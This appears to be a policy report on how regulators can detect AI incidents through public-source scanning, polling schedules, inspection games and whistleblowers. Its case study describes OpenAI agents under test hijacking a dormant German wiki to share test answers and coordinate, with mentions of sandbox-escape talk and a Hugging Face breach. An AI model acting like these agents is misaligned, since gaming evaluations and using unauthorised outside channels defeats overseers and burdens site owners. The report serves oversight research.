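A scanning system starts by collecting items from a list of sources, so it can miss an incident if the right website isn't on the list. For example, a system that covers news and security advisories would not normally check an old wiki for German programmers.

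The system then removes duplicates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025, or more than four reports per incident. Counting every report as a new event would make one widely covered case look like many incidents, but merging reports too readily can hide a second incident at the same company.

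Next, the system classifies each item as a release, an incident or neither, and estimates how serious it is. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no standard way of classifying incidents. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes, some sorting incidents by cause and others by harm, but nobody has applied any one of them to the whole database. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by sorting items by the legal duty they might trigger. An unknown model on an API list would go to the staff who check transparency reports, and a break-in to those who handle incidents.

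Someone then has to verify the item by finding the original log, post or model page behind the story. Ten news articles that repeat one agency report count as one source. The person checking should also establish when the event happened, because an article published today may describe something from months earlier.

Identifying the developer is often harder. Account names, network addresses and repeated phrases can point to a company, but usually only the company's own records can confirm the link.

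Finally, the system passes the finding to someone who can act on it. A useful alert includes the date of the event, the date it was discovered, links to the evidence and how confident the analyst is about which developer was involved. An alert that doesn't identify the developer can still be worth sending to a cybersecurity agency, which can warn the owner of the affected site.

### False alarms

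Relevant items are rare, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a system reads 10,000 items a day, of which five are relevant. If it flags 90 per cent of the relevant items and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will produce about 100 false alarms a day and only four or five correct flags.

True finds = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

False alarms = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Share of alerts that are real = 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 100) ≈ 4.3 per cent

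Staff would receive about 104 alerts a day, and only four or five of them would matter. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take more than 17 hours of work a day.

| Classifier | True finds per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.5 | 100 | 4.3% |
| Finds every relevant item | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |

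Cutting false alarms therefore helps staff far more than finding the last few relevant items. But a stricter filter usually misses more relevant items, and those misses are unlikely to be random. The system is more likely to miss an incident that a site owner reports in a single forum post than a break-in that fifty newspapers cover, because it has only one chance to catch the post, which may be the earliest warning.

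A second, independent check can remove many of the false alarms. If it rejected 90 per cent of them and kept 95 per cent of the real alerts, staff would see about 14 alerts a day, roughly four of them real. The check has to use different evidence, because two programs that read the same mistaken article will probably make the same mistake.

### How four researchers found the German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers. It is about 25 years old and had received only around 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Most of the dates below come from Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

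| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test edits on a practice page of another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's network addresses view the site |
| 22 June | The surge ends |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |
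| Late August | The researchers find the activity |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident |

The agents were taking timed tests. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) explain in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* that each agent had to answer a series of questions using figures from public statistics websites. Agents that were further along wrote down the questions and their answers for others taking the same test. The agents kept no memory from one test to the next, but their messages stayed on the wiki.

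Outsiders still do not know the purpose of these tests. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the researchers who found the wiki were unsure whether the agents were in training or under evaluation. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) says the activity was probably a test of hacking ability, which is hard to reconcile with questions about public statistics.

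The researchers were Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, who worked with the AI safety group Nightingale Collective. After the Hugging Face breach in July, they wondered whether other agents had left traces online. According to Willison, they asked the AI model Kimi K3 where an agent with restricted web access might still be able to write. Its suggestions included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. The researchers used a script to explore each category. A further question produced the name of an old wiki program of the kind DseWiki uses.

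They found the activity because they had worked out where to look. A system that searches the news would have found nothing before 4 September. The method also needed no special access, so an authority with a few technical staff could have tried it.

The moderator noticed something wrong on 2 June, nine days after the first posts on DseWiki. But the posts looked like spam, so the moderator, a volunteer, had no particular reason to contact an AI regulator. Another 94 days passed before the public learned that AI agents were responsible.

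### The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, describes several clues the researchers had. The editors worked faster than people can and focused on the kind of technical questions that AI companies use in tests. About half had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

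The names are weaker evidence than they appear. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents mostly built their names from pieces of other names they could see on the wiki, and only 6 per cent of the pieces were new. Thousands of similar names could therefore come from a few early ones, which an impostor could have created.

Network data supported the link to OpenAI. ICT Business reports that about 98.5 per cent of the agents' edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. Many other companies use Azure too, so this evidence alone could not confirm the link.

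The technology site tbreak reports that someone visited the wiki from OpenAI's network addresses on 21 June and that activity then fell. The timing suggests that someone at OpenAI saw the messages and stopped the agents. But the researchers could not confirm this from outside the company, and the agents' tests might have ended that day for another reason.

OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, which settled the question of attribution, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). It did not say when it had learned of this. If an employee recognised the activity on 21 June, 75 days passed before the public heard about it. Reuters' unnamed sources said officials had known for "weeks", which could be true of senior managers even if other staff knew in June. The European Commission would not say when it received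 OpenAI's filing, so the filing does not help establish when OpenAI knew.

### Why the edit counts differ

The accounts of the case give several totals.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 5,929 | Edits by agents that wrote at least once on a page about test questions |
| 13,661 | Edits in the released archive, without three accounts marked as human |
| 14,591 | All saved revisions in the released archive |
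| Over 15,000 | Agent edits that the researchers described to Reuters |
| Nearly 17,000 | Agent edits on DseWiki, according to ICT Business |
| About 18,000 | Posts in the researchers' summary |

The two archive totals differ only by the three human accounts. The larger figures are harder to explain. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, explains that some attempted edits are missing from the archive, so the higher totals may include edits whose text did not survive, and they may also include posts on related wikis. Neither explanation fully accounts for the gap between 15,000 and 18,000, and journalists used "edits", "posts" and "messages" almost interchangeably.

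An authority assessing how far the agents cooperated should probably start with the 5,929 edits, less than a third of the headline figure of 18,000. De Marzo and colleagues excluded, among others, a group of 753 account names used on the evening of 18 June to post links to a government dataset. Those agents had also written where they shouldn't have, but they were not sharing test answers.

The number of agents is also uncertain, because an agent can use more than one name. The released archive contains 3,103 names, and Ars Technica gives 3,700. Lütje tried to count the tests instead, using a random calendar date that the testing system attached to each one. He estimated that about 876 separate tests had left traces on the wiki, though other methods gave 800 to 1,400.

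### What volunteers found afterwards

The researchers published their data, and others began using it within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the data to his own AI agent and told the agent to search the web for the same odd names and phrases. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, he belongs to an online group called Swarmchasers, which traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

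Others searched for identical strings of data, or for the obscure questions the agents had been trying to answer, such as one about cancer rates in Iowa. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, used a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which showed agents requesting a single campus news address tens of thousands of times (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

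Satter and Seetharaman had reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups by 9 September for *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. DeGraff counted at least ten sites, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. The lists overlap, so the counts can't be added together. All the investigators Reuters spoke to agreed that there were more than ten sites, but Reuters could not independently verify each claim.

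Most of the finds were small, and many still lack independent confirmation. Axios reported that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company, and that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Matching names and phrases make a common origin likely, but they are weaker evidence than a developer's confirmation.

The searches are also biased, because volunteers who start with the names and phrases on DseWiki will mainly find more traces of the same agents. They would probably have missed any messages that another developer's agents left in a different style on other sites. The finds are good evidence that the activity went beyond one wiki, but they are little help in judging whether OpenAI's agents behave worse than other developers' agents.

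Scanning can also help the people affected. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters on 9 September that OpenAI had not contacted him. An authority that found the activity first could have warned him and asked him to keep the logs.

### How two incident databases recorded the case

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches the news daily. For each event it finds, software generates a summary, a reason for classifying the event as an incident or a hazard, and labels for the industry, the type of harm and the people affected. The entry also links to related articles. The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views.

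The OECD's monitor produced at least three entries for the wiki case. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* places the takeover in spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates the start of the takeover to May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* gives no year and combines the case with the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI treated the two as unrelated.

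The software may have filled in the wrong years because Reuters' first story referred to "this spring" and "May" without naming the year. A basic check could catch such errors by comparing the event date with the date of the earliest article and flagging any gap of more than a year for a person to review.

Errors like these can distort statistics drawn from the monitor. A chart of incidents by year could show one event in 2023 and another in 2024 instead of a single event in 2026. The third entry also describes a largely dormant wiki as "critical online infrastructure". Serious disruptions of critical infrastructure have the shortest reporting deadline in the EU's Code of Practice, so an official who trusted the label could treat the case as far more urgent than it is.

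The AI Incident Database handled the case better. It accepts reports from the public, and editors group those about the same event. The database's *DSEWiki* shows a single incident with three reports, dated 24 May 2026. The summary marks claims the editors had not confirmed with words such as "reportedly" and "apparently". However, coverage depends on people submitting reports. Sidhu and colleagues note that the database encourages them with a leaderboard of contributors.

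Both databases recorded the incident from other people's reports, so a regulator can use them to learn about past cases but should still search original sources itself.

### Sorting incidents into phases

Even an accurate database can't easily show whether a type of incident is becoming more common. Reports may rise because systems fail more often, because more people use them, or because journalists have become more interested. Abraham and colleagues, including Sean McGregor, who developed the AI Incident Database, try to separate these causes with methods from public health.

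They divide the growth of an incident type into six phases:

1. **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has observed an incident.
2. **Rare occurrence:** incidents appear occasionally.
3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** incidents grow faster than use of the system, without effective controls.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated:** incidents settle at a high level.
5. **Endemic and mitigated:** incidents continue, but controls reduce their number and severity.
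6. **Rare and mitigated:** incidents are infrequent and less severe.

The method first corrects for the delay between an event and its report. It then divides the number of incidents by a measure of use and adjusts for media attention.

The researchers tested this on self-driving cars because companies testing them in California must report collisions and the state publishes the miles driven. They compared these records with 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025. The database had no incidents in 57 per cent of the months. They concluded that statistical models could not reliably determine the phase from such data alone, but that a panel of experts could use the models to inform its judgement.

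The method would be difficult to apply to the 2026 agent incidents because outsiders don't know how many agents the developers ran. The incidents could belong to the second phase or the third, depending on whether they increased faster than the use of agents. A regulator could ask developers for the total hours their agents ran each month. It could then tell whether ten incidents in a month meant that agents had become less reliable or that companies were using more of them.

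### The comparison with disease surveillance

Health agencies have used news and informal reports to look for outbreaks since the 1990s. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) studied outbreaks that the World Health Organization had confirmed between 1996 and 2009. Over that period, the median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to about 14, and the median time to the first public report fell from about 40 days to 19. These figures cover every channel, so better laboratories and stricter international reporting rules may explain part of the improvement.

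The German wiki case took much longer to become public. The moderator noticed the posts after nine days, but the first public report that agents had written them came 103 days after the activity on DseWiki began. One case can't establish a typical delay. In the self-driving study, Abraham and colleagues found a mean reporting delay of 170 days, but a few late articles about old accidents can raise a mean considerably, so the first news of a typical accident may have come much sooner.

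The comparison holds best for incidents with visible effects on outsiders. A doctor who sees several unusual cases of pneumonia and a moderator who sees thousands of strange posts both have an early sign of something larger. But the doctor usually knows which health office to call and can send samples to a laboratory. The moderator has no equivalent office to call, and the evidence that would confirm the cause is on the developer's servers.

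Outbreaks also tend to give investigators more chances to notice them, because an infection that spreads produces new patients. A health agency that misses the first patient may notice the tenth. An AI agent, however, can enter a server once, copy its files and leave no trace visible to the public. Monitoring more news sources would do little to shorten the delay in detecting incidents like this.

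### What public sources miss

Scanning will usually miss internal use, confidential previews and near misses, unless someone leaks the information or the model leaves traces on an outside system.

Even a detailed public record covers only part of what happened. The operator of DseWiki also published its request log, which shows visits to pages as well as edits. Lütje found 7,254 names in it, more than twice as many as in the archive of edits. A search of the edit history alone would have missed 2,578 of them, because they were never used to save an edit or open the editing form.

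The log shows which pages the agents requested, but not whether the pages arrived or how the agents used them. Lütje found no robust link between cooperation and progress on the tests. He could not test whether the agents' answers became more accurate, because only OpenAI has the results. A regulator would have to ask the company whether the agents had gained anything from cheating.

Public evidence can also disappear. According to De Marzo and colleagues, the wiki's moderator deleted almost all of the agents' pages, typically about 15 days after they were created. The researchers recovered the deleted text only because the site's operator still had it and agreed to help. If the operator had kept no backups or hadn't answered, an investigator who arrived in late August might have found little more than a few leftover links.

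## How often to check a public channel

An official who checked the German wiki once a month would have had a roughly even chance of seeing any one of the agents' pages before the moderator deleted it, while one who checked every week would have seen most of them. Repeatedly checking a known source for changes is called polling. Engineers and economists have long studied how often to poll, mostly for search engines, machines that fail unnoticed, and firms that inspectors visit.

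### The delay from regular checks

Suppose that new models appear on a developer's public model list at random, at an average rate of *r* per day, and that a program checks the list every *T* days. A model that appears just after a check waits almost *T* days, and one that appears just before the next check waits almost no time. Every moment in between is equally likely, so:

mean delay = *T* / 2

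Checks can also miss things. Let *p* be the probability that a single check notices a change that is waiting to be found, and suppose that each check succeeds or fails independently of the others. Noticing the change then takes 1/*p* checks on average. The first comes *T*/2 days after the change on average, and each further check adds *T* days:

mean delay = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

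A weekly check that catches everything has a mean delay of 3.5 days. If each check misses half of what is there, the mean delay rises to 10.5 days. A daily check that also misses half has a mean delay of 1.5 days, which is still shorter than that of the perfect weekly check.

A regulator may also want to know how often its records are right. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, studied this for search engines, which store copies of web pages and have to revisit the originals. They define freshness as the share of time that a copy matches its source. They assume that changes follow a Poisson process, meaning that changes happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. The chance that nothing has changed *t* days after a check is then e^(−*rt*), and averaging this from one check to the next gives:

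share of time the record is current = (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

For a developer that releases a model every 21 days on average, *r* is 1/21, and perfect checks give these results:

| Time between checks | Mean delay | Share of time current |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 53% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 85% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 98% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 99.9% |

Moving from weekly to daily checks saves three days per release, and moving from daily to hourly checks saves less than half a day more. If a specialist then takes six days to read the alert, as in the earlier break-in example, the authority would gain far more by shortening that delay.

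Spacing checks evenly also helps keep a record current. By Cho and Garcia-Molina's formulas, a record that is current 85 per cent of the time when checked every seven days would be current only 75 per cent of the time if the same number of checks came at random times. Random timing leaves some long gaps, and more releases fall into a long gap than a short one.

### Weighing the cost of checks against the cost of delay

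Let *c* be the cost of one check and *d* the cost of each day that one event goes unnoticed. Checks cost *c*/*T* per day. Events arrive at rate *r* and wait *T*/2 days on average, so delay costs *rdT*/2 per day:

total cost per day = *c*/*T* + *rdT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *rd*/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

*T* = √(2*c* / (*rd*))

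*Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* analyzes the same trade-off for machines. It approximates frequent checks by a continuous rate and gives an explicit solution when the loss is proportional to how long a failure goes undetected.

If a check costs $50 in an official's time, a day's delay costs $100 and a release comes every 21 days, the best interval between checks is √21, or about 4.6 days. If a script cuts the cost of a check to 50 cents, the best interval falls to about 11 hours, because cutting the cost to a hundredth justifies ten times as many checks. But the cost has to include the time staff spend on false alarms, so a script that raises one at every run is still expensive.

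Checks should also be more frequent if they sometimes miss changes. Replacing *T*/2 with the longer delay for imperfect checks gives *T* = √(*c* / (*rd*(1/*p* − 1/2))). If each check catches only half of the changes, the best interval in the $50 example falls from 4.6 days to 2.6.

*d* is the hardest number to estimate, since nobody knows the cost of a day's ignorance of a new model. Fortunately, the answer isn't very sensitive to it. If the true cost of delay is four times the official's guess, the chosen interval will be twice the ideal one, but the total cost will be only 25 per cent above the minimum.

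Some events also come to light without any check. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* models a machine that fails at one time and shows symptoms later, so an inspection is useful only if it falls between the two. For a flagship launch, the symptom is news coverage, which appears almost at once. If officials would hear of the launch from the news after one day anyway, weekly checks would shorten their average wait by less than two hours. If nobody would report a quiet change to a model list for a month, weekly checks would cut the average wait from 30 days to 3.5. An authority should therefore mainly check sources that journalists ignore.

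### Dividing a fixed budget of checks

An authority with many sources has to decide how often to check each one. Let source *i* have event rate *r_i* and cost of delay *d_i*, and let *f_i* be the number of evenly spaced checks it gets per day. The mean delay is 1/(2*f_i*), so delay at that source costs *r_i d_i*/(2*f_i*) per day. A small increase in checks reduces this cost at a rate of *r_i d_i*/(2*f_i*²). If that rate were higher at one source than at another, the authority could gain by moving checks between them. At the best division it is the same everywhere, which means that:

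*f_i* is proportional to √(*r_i d_i*)

*Who Should Google Scholar Update More Often?* (Bastopcu and Ulukus, 2020) proves this rule for a service that keeps citation counts for many researchers and can't update them all at once. The paper belongs to the study of "age of information", which measures how out of date a receiver's latest information is, but it uses a different measure, the average number of citations added since the last update. That number equals the event rate times the mean delay, so the regulator's problem has the same solution.

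Suppose that an authority can make 70 checks a week across three pages.

| Page | Events per year | Checks per week if delay costs the same everywhere | Checks per week if delay costs 16 times as much for incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer's model list | 16 | 40 | 28 |
| Small developer's model list | 4 | 20 | 14 |
| A developer's incident page | 1 | 10 | 28 |

The large developer's page has 16 times as many events as the incident page but gets only four times as many checks, because each extra check of the same page saves less time than the last. If an incident matters 16 times as much as a release, the two pages get the same number of checks. If delay matters equally on every page, the square-root rule produces 22 per cent less total delay here than checking every page equally often. Dividing the checks in proportion to the number of events always gives the same total delay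 as dividing them equally.

### Why a target for current records can mislead

The square-root rule minimises the harm from delay. An authority that wants to maximise freshness, the share of its records that are current, may need a very different schedule. Cho and Garcia-Molina consider five pages that change between one and five times a day, with a budget of five checks a day. They calculate how to divide the checks to maximise freshness, and how to divide them to minimise age, which they define as the time since an outdated copy stopped matching its source. The last row below applies the square-root rule to the same pages.

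| Target | Page changing 1× a day | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most records current | 1.15 checks | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Lowest age | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| Least delay over all changes | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.33 |

The first target counts a record only as current or not, so the page that changes most gets no checks. A copy of that page would be wrong again within hours of any check, and checking a slower page would keep a record current for longer. Cho and Garcia-Molina compare a page that changes nine times a day with one that changes once a day. They roughly calculate that a single well-timed check gains, on average, a quarter of a day of freshness for the slow page and a thirty-sixth of a day for the fast one.

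Minimising age leads to nearly equal checks across sources, because age counts from the first missed change and ignores any that follow. A regulator usually cares about every release and incident, so total delay across all of them is the better target. A public promise to keep, say, 95 per cent of records current would give staff a reason to neglect the busiest source.

The conflict disappears when checks are much more frequent than events. The share of time that a record is out of date is then approximately *rT*/2, which is the event rate times the mean delay, so both targets lead to the square-root rule if delay is equally harmful everywhere. The choice of target hardly matters when an authority checks daily on a developer that releases a model every few weeks, but it would matter for a forum or incident feed that changes several times a day.

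### When the developer chooses its moment

The average delay of *T*/2 applies when the timing of events is unrelated to the timing of checks. But companies time some announcements, and a developer that wants to keep a release or disclosure from officials for as long as possible could exploit a predictable schedule. If it knows that an official checks every Monday at nine, it can publish at five past nine and delay discovery by almost the whole interval, *T*, about twice the average.

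The authority could instead make one hidden check in each period, at a uniformly random time. Suppose that the developer acts when a fraction *x* of the period has passed. With probability 1 − *x*, this period's check is still to come, after an average of (1 − *x*)*T*/2 days. With probability *x*, the check has already happened, and the developer gains the rest of the period plus an average of half the next one. Together:

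expected delay = *T*[(1 − *x*)²/2 + *x*(3/2 − *x*)] = *T*(1 + *x* − *x*²)/2

The developer does best at *x* = 1/2, the middle of the period, where the expected delay is 0.625*T*. So hidden random checks remove most of the developer's advantage.

A simpler schedule does even better as long as it stays secret. *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (2019) considers guards who pass a point that an attacker might attack. If the attacker can't see the guards, the defender can send the first at a secret, uniformly random time and the rest at fixed intervals of *T*. Whenever the attacker strikes, the wait for the next guard is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T*, so the mean wait is *T*/2. But a developer that learns the time of one check can work out all the others.

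Keeping check times secret doesn't help once the developer can see a check happen. A developer that acts right after a check always goes unnoticed until the next one, and with one check per *T* days that gap averages *T* on any schedule. *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (2019) studies this kind of visible inspector and points out that the attacker can also choose how long to wait after the patroller leaves. With one check at a random time in each *T*-day period, a patient developer can wait for a check that comes very early in its period, then act and go unnoticed for up to 1.5*T* on average.

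| Schedule, with one check per *T* days on average | Developer ignores the checks | Developer picks its moment but can't see checks | Developer sees each check and acts straight after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, known times | 0.5*T* | *T* | *T* |
| Fixed interval, secret start | 0.5*T* | 0.5*T* | *T* |
| One random time per period | 0.58*T* | 0.625*T* | *T* |
| Constant chance at every moment | *T* | *T* | *T* |

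A developer may notice when a regulator checks the developer's own website. The site records every visit, and the developer may recognise a government network address, just as the German wiki's operator could see visits from OpenAI's addresses. The developer normally has no such record for a news site or leaderboard that someone else runs.

For automated checks that use few resources, the simplest answer is to make *T* small. A developer that evades an hourly check gains about an hour, which is hardly worth the planning. Timing matters more when each check takes substantial resources, such as a fresh safety test of a released model or a visit to a company's offices. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* studies how best to randomize the timing of a fixed number of hidden inspections, assuming that the other side picks the worst moment for the inspector. *Imperfect Inspection Games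 over Time* extends the single-inspection case by allowing the inspection to miss a violation or raise a false alarm. An authority may also have to spread its staff over several targets. For that problem, Klaška, Musil and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling*, measure the damage by the time from the start of an intrusion to its detection, and prove that the defender always has an optimal strategy.

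### Random and periodic inspections

Inspections can change what a company does as well as reveal it. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality can rise or fall over time, depending partly on effort that only the firm can see. A regulator pays for each inspection and publishes the result, and the firm profits from a good reputation. The regulator wants the firm to make full effort at all times and may also value the information itself.

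"Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews" proves that the best inspection schedule depends on whether the regulator mainly wants information or mainly wants to keep up the firm's effort. If it mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed dates, because an inspection soon after the last one would reveal little. If it mainly wants to keep up effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment, because a firm that knows the date can relax after one inspection and make an effort only before the next. The paper calls this "window dressing".

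The saving from random timing can be large. Let λ be the yearly rate at which quality can change, ρ the yearly rate at which the firm discounts future income, and *k* the cost of full effort relative to the income from a perfect reputation. Effort today pays only if its effect survives until the next inspection, *w* years away. The firm keeps up its effort if, at every moment:

expected value of e^(−(ρ + λ)*w*) ≥ *q*, where *q* = *k*(ρ + λ)/λ

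With fixed dates, this condition is hardest to meet just after an inspection, so the interval can't exceed ln(1/*q*)/(ρ + λ) years. With random inspections, the condition is equally hard to meet at all times, and a rate of (ρ + λ)*q*/(1 − *q*) per year is enough. Varas and colleagues use λ = 1, ρ = 0.1 and *k* = 0.2 in one example. If the unit of time is a year, fixed inspections must come at least every 16 or 17 months, but random inspections need to come only every 39 months on average.

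When both purposes matter, the best schedule may combine fixed and random inspections. The regulator leaves a firm alone for a set time after each inspection, then inspects some of the firms whose time has run out and puts the others on a list for random inspection. If information has value in itself, fixed dates tend to work better when inspections take few resources, and random dates when inspections take many resources or effort is burdensome for firms.

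This suggests different schedules for different tasks. Regular polling suits officials who want to know which models a developer has released, because they mainly need information. Unannounced checks would work better for finding out whether the developer still reviews its agents' logs as its safety framework promises, because the company could prepare for a known date. Varas and colleagues' model leaves out fines, though, and they expect that limited fines would make periodic reviews more attractive. The model's main version also leaves out self-reporting and outside news, both of which AI regulators rely on.

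*Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) adds fines and self-reported breaches. It also drops the assumption that the regulator can commit to a schedule, and this reverses the result. Predictable inspections are then best, because the company notices when the regulator skips one. If inspections are random, a regulator short of money can quietly skip some, and the company, expecting this, has less reason to comply. A regulator that can commit does better with random inspections, for example by having one office draw the dates and another carry out the inspections, with records that outsiders can verify.

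Their best schedule also includes lower penalties for early disclosure. Otherwise a company that discovers a breach just after an inspection may keep quiet and hope to fix it before the next one. A developer that found an agent's break-in months before its next audit would be tempted to do the same.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI releases

Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the Poisson assumption on about 720,000 web pages from 270 popular sites, which they visited daily for four months in 1999. The assumption fitted very well for pages that changed every ten days on average. But daily visits were too infrequent to show how the fastest-changing pages behaved, and four months was too short to study pages that rarely change. Many developers' pages could be among those that rarely change.

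The time of day of a check also matters. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites a study that found that most web pages change between 5am and 5pm Silicon Valley time, Monday to Friday. In Brussels, that is normally 2pm to 2am. If a developer's releases were spread evenly over those hours, an official who checked at 9am the next morning would learn of them 13 hours late on average. An automatic check at 2am would cut the average delay to six hours, if someone was awake to read the alert.

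Releases may also come in clusters, for instance when one developer responds to another's launch. Bastopcu and Ulukus acknowledge the same problem with citations, which arrive in batches when a journal publishes an issue and can reach several co-authors at once. The mean delay is still *T*/2 if the timing of the clusters is unrelated to the timing of the checks, but the formula for current records no longer holds. The rule for dividing checks also becomes less reliable, because it counts each source separately. One launch may change a model list, an app and a leaderboard on the same morning, and a regulator who has checked one of them will learn little more from the other two.

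The rates are uncertain. Even if OpenAI's releases followed a Poisson process, the three between June and September 2026 would be statistically compatible with a true rate from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times it. The best interval depends on the square root of the rate, which reduces the effect of this error, so an interval based on the observed rate would cost at most about a third more than the ideal one. Rates can also change, so a schedule based on last year's releases may be wrong for this year's.

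Officials can time their checks better by reacting to hints, such as an unfamiliar model on a leaderboard or the date of a developer conference. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) extends the web-crawling model to include signals that a page may have changed, and argues that assuming these signals are reliable is unrealistic. An authority could check hourly for a few days after a hint and return to daily checks if nothing appears.

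Repeated checks may also all fail for the same reason. If a developer moves its model list to a new address, a script that reads the old page will miss every later release, however often it runs. The formula with *p* would predict a short delay, but the actual delay would last until someone noticed. As with false alarms, the remedy is a second check that uses a different source.

Finally, the harm from each day of delay is rarely the same. An attack that is still spreading may do more damage on its fifth day than on its first, which calls for more frequent checks than a constant *d* suggests. If an authority wants to test a model before the public can use it, most of the loss occurs at release, so even checking the public release page every minute would be too late.

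## Whistleblowers, evaluators and other regulators as sources

A developer's public pages won't show what an agent did during a private test, however often an official checks them. Employees, outside evaluators, suppliers, customers and victims may each know part of what happened, but they can fail to tell a regulator because they are afraid, are bound by contracts or don't understand what they have seen.

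### Who may know before the regulator

| Source | What they can see | What may keep them silent | Protection or duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Logs, internal messages, decisions | Fear of dismissal | SB 53; EU Whistleblower Directive |
| Outside evaluator | Models, test results, some internal records | Contract terms; fear of losing access | None under SB 53; may use the EU's whistleblower tool |
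| Cloud provider | Computing use and network traffic | Promises of confidentiality to customers | No reporting duty under SB 53 |
| Business customer | Faults in products built on the model | Dependence on the developer | Right to complain to the AI Office |
| Victim | The intrusion and the damage | May not know that AI was involved | May report to Cal OES as a member of the public |

Evaluators used to see much less than employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside groups often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo, which does such tests itself, argues that these tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

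Evaluators gained wider access in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But the assessment period ended on 16 March and METR published the report in May, so a regulator who relied on it would have learned of any danger about two months late.

Many agents run on computers rented from cloud providers. Microsoft, whose cloud carried most of the agents' edits on the German wiki, could probably have matched the network addresses to a customer's account. But an agent's web traffic can look like any other program's, so a cloud company may have no reason to check.

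A business that builds on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the AI Act. A well-supported complaint can give the office a factual basis for an inquiry, according to Mondaq. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* requires the business to identify itself and sign the form. This requirement may deter a small company that can't easily switch to another model.

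Victims often know early that something happened, as Hugging Face did when it went to the police. In California, they can also report a critical safety incident to Cal OES. But under the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, Cal OES "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review reports from the public, so an understaffed office could lawfully leave a victim's report unread.

### What SB 53 protects

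SB 53 gives its main protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a frontier developer may not punish such an employee, or use a contract to silence them, for disclosing either of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
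- The developer has violated SB 53's transparency and reporting rules.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, but doesn't need proof. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They don't have to raise it inside the company first.

Other employees have a narrower right under California's general whistleblower law, which protects them when they report a violation of law to a government agency. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this includes violations of SB 53. Any employee who reasonably believes the company missed its 15-day deadline can therefore report both that failure and the incident.

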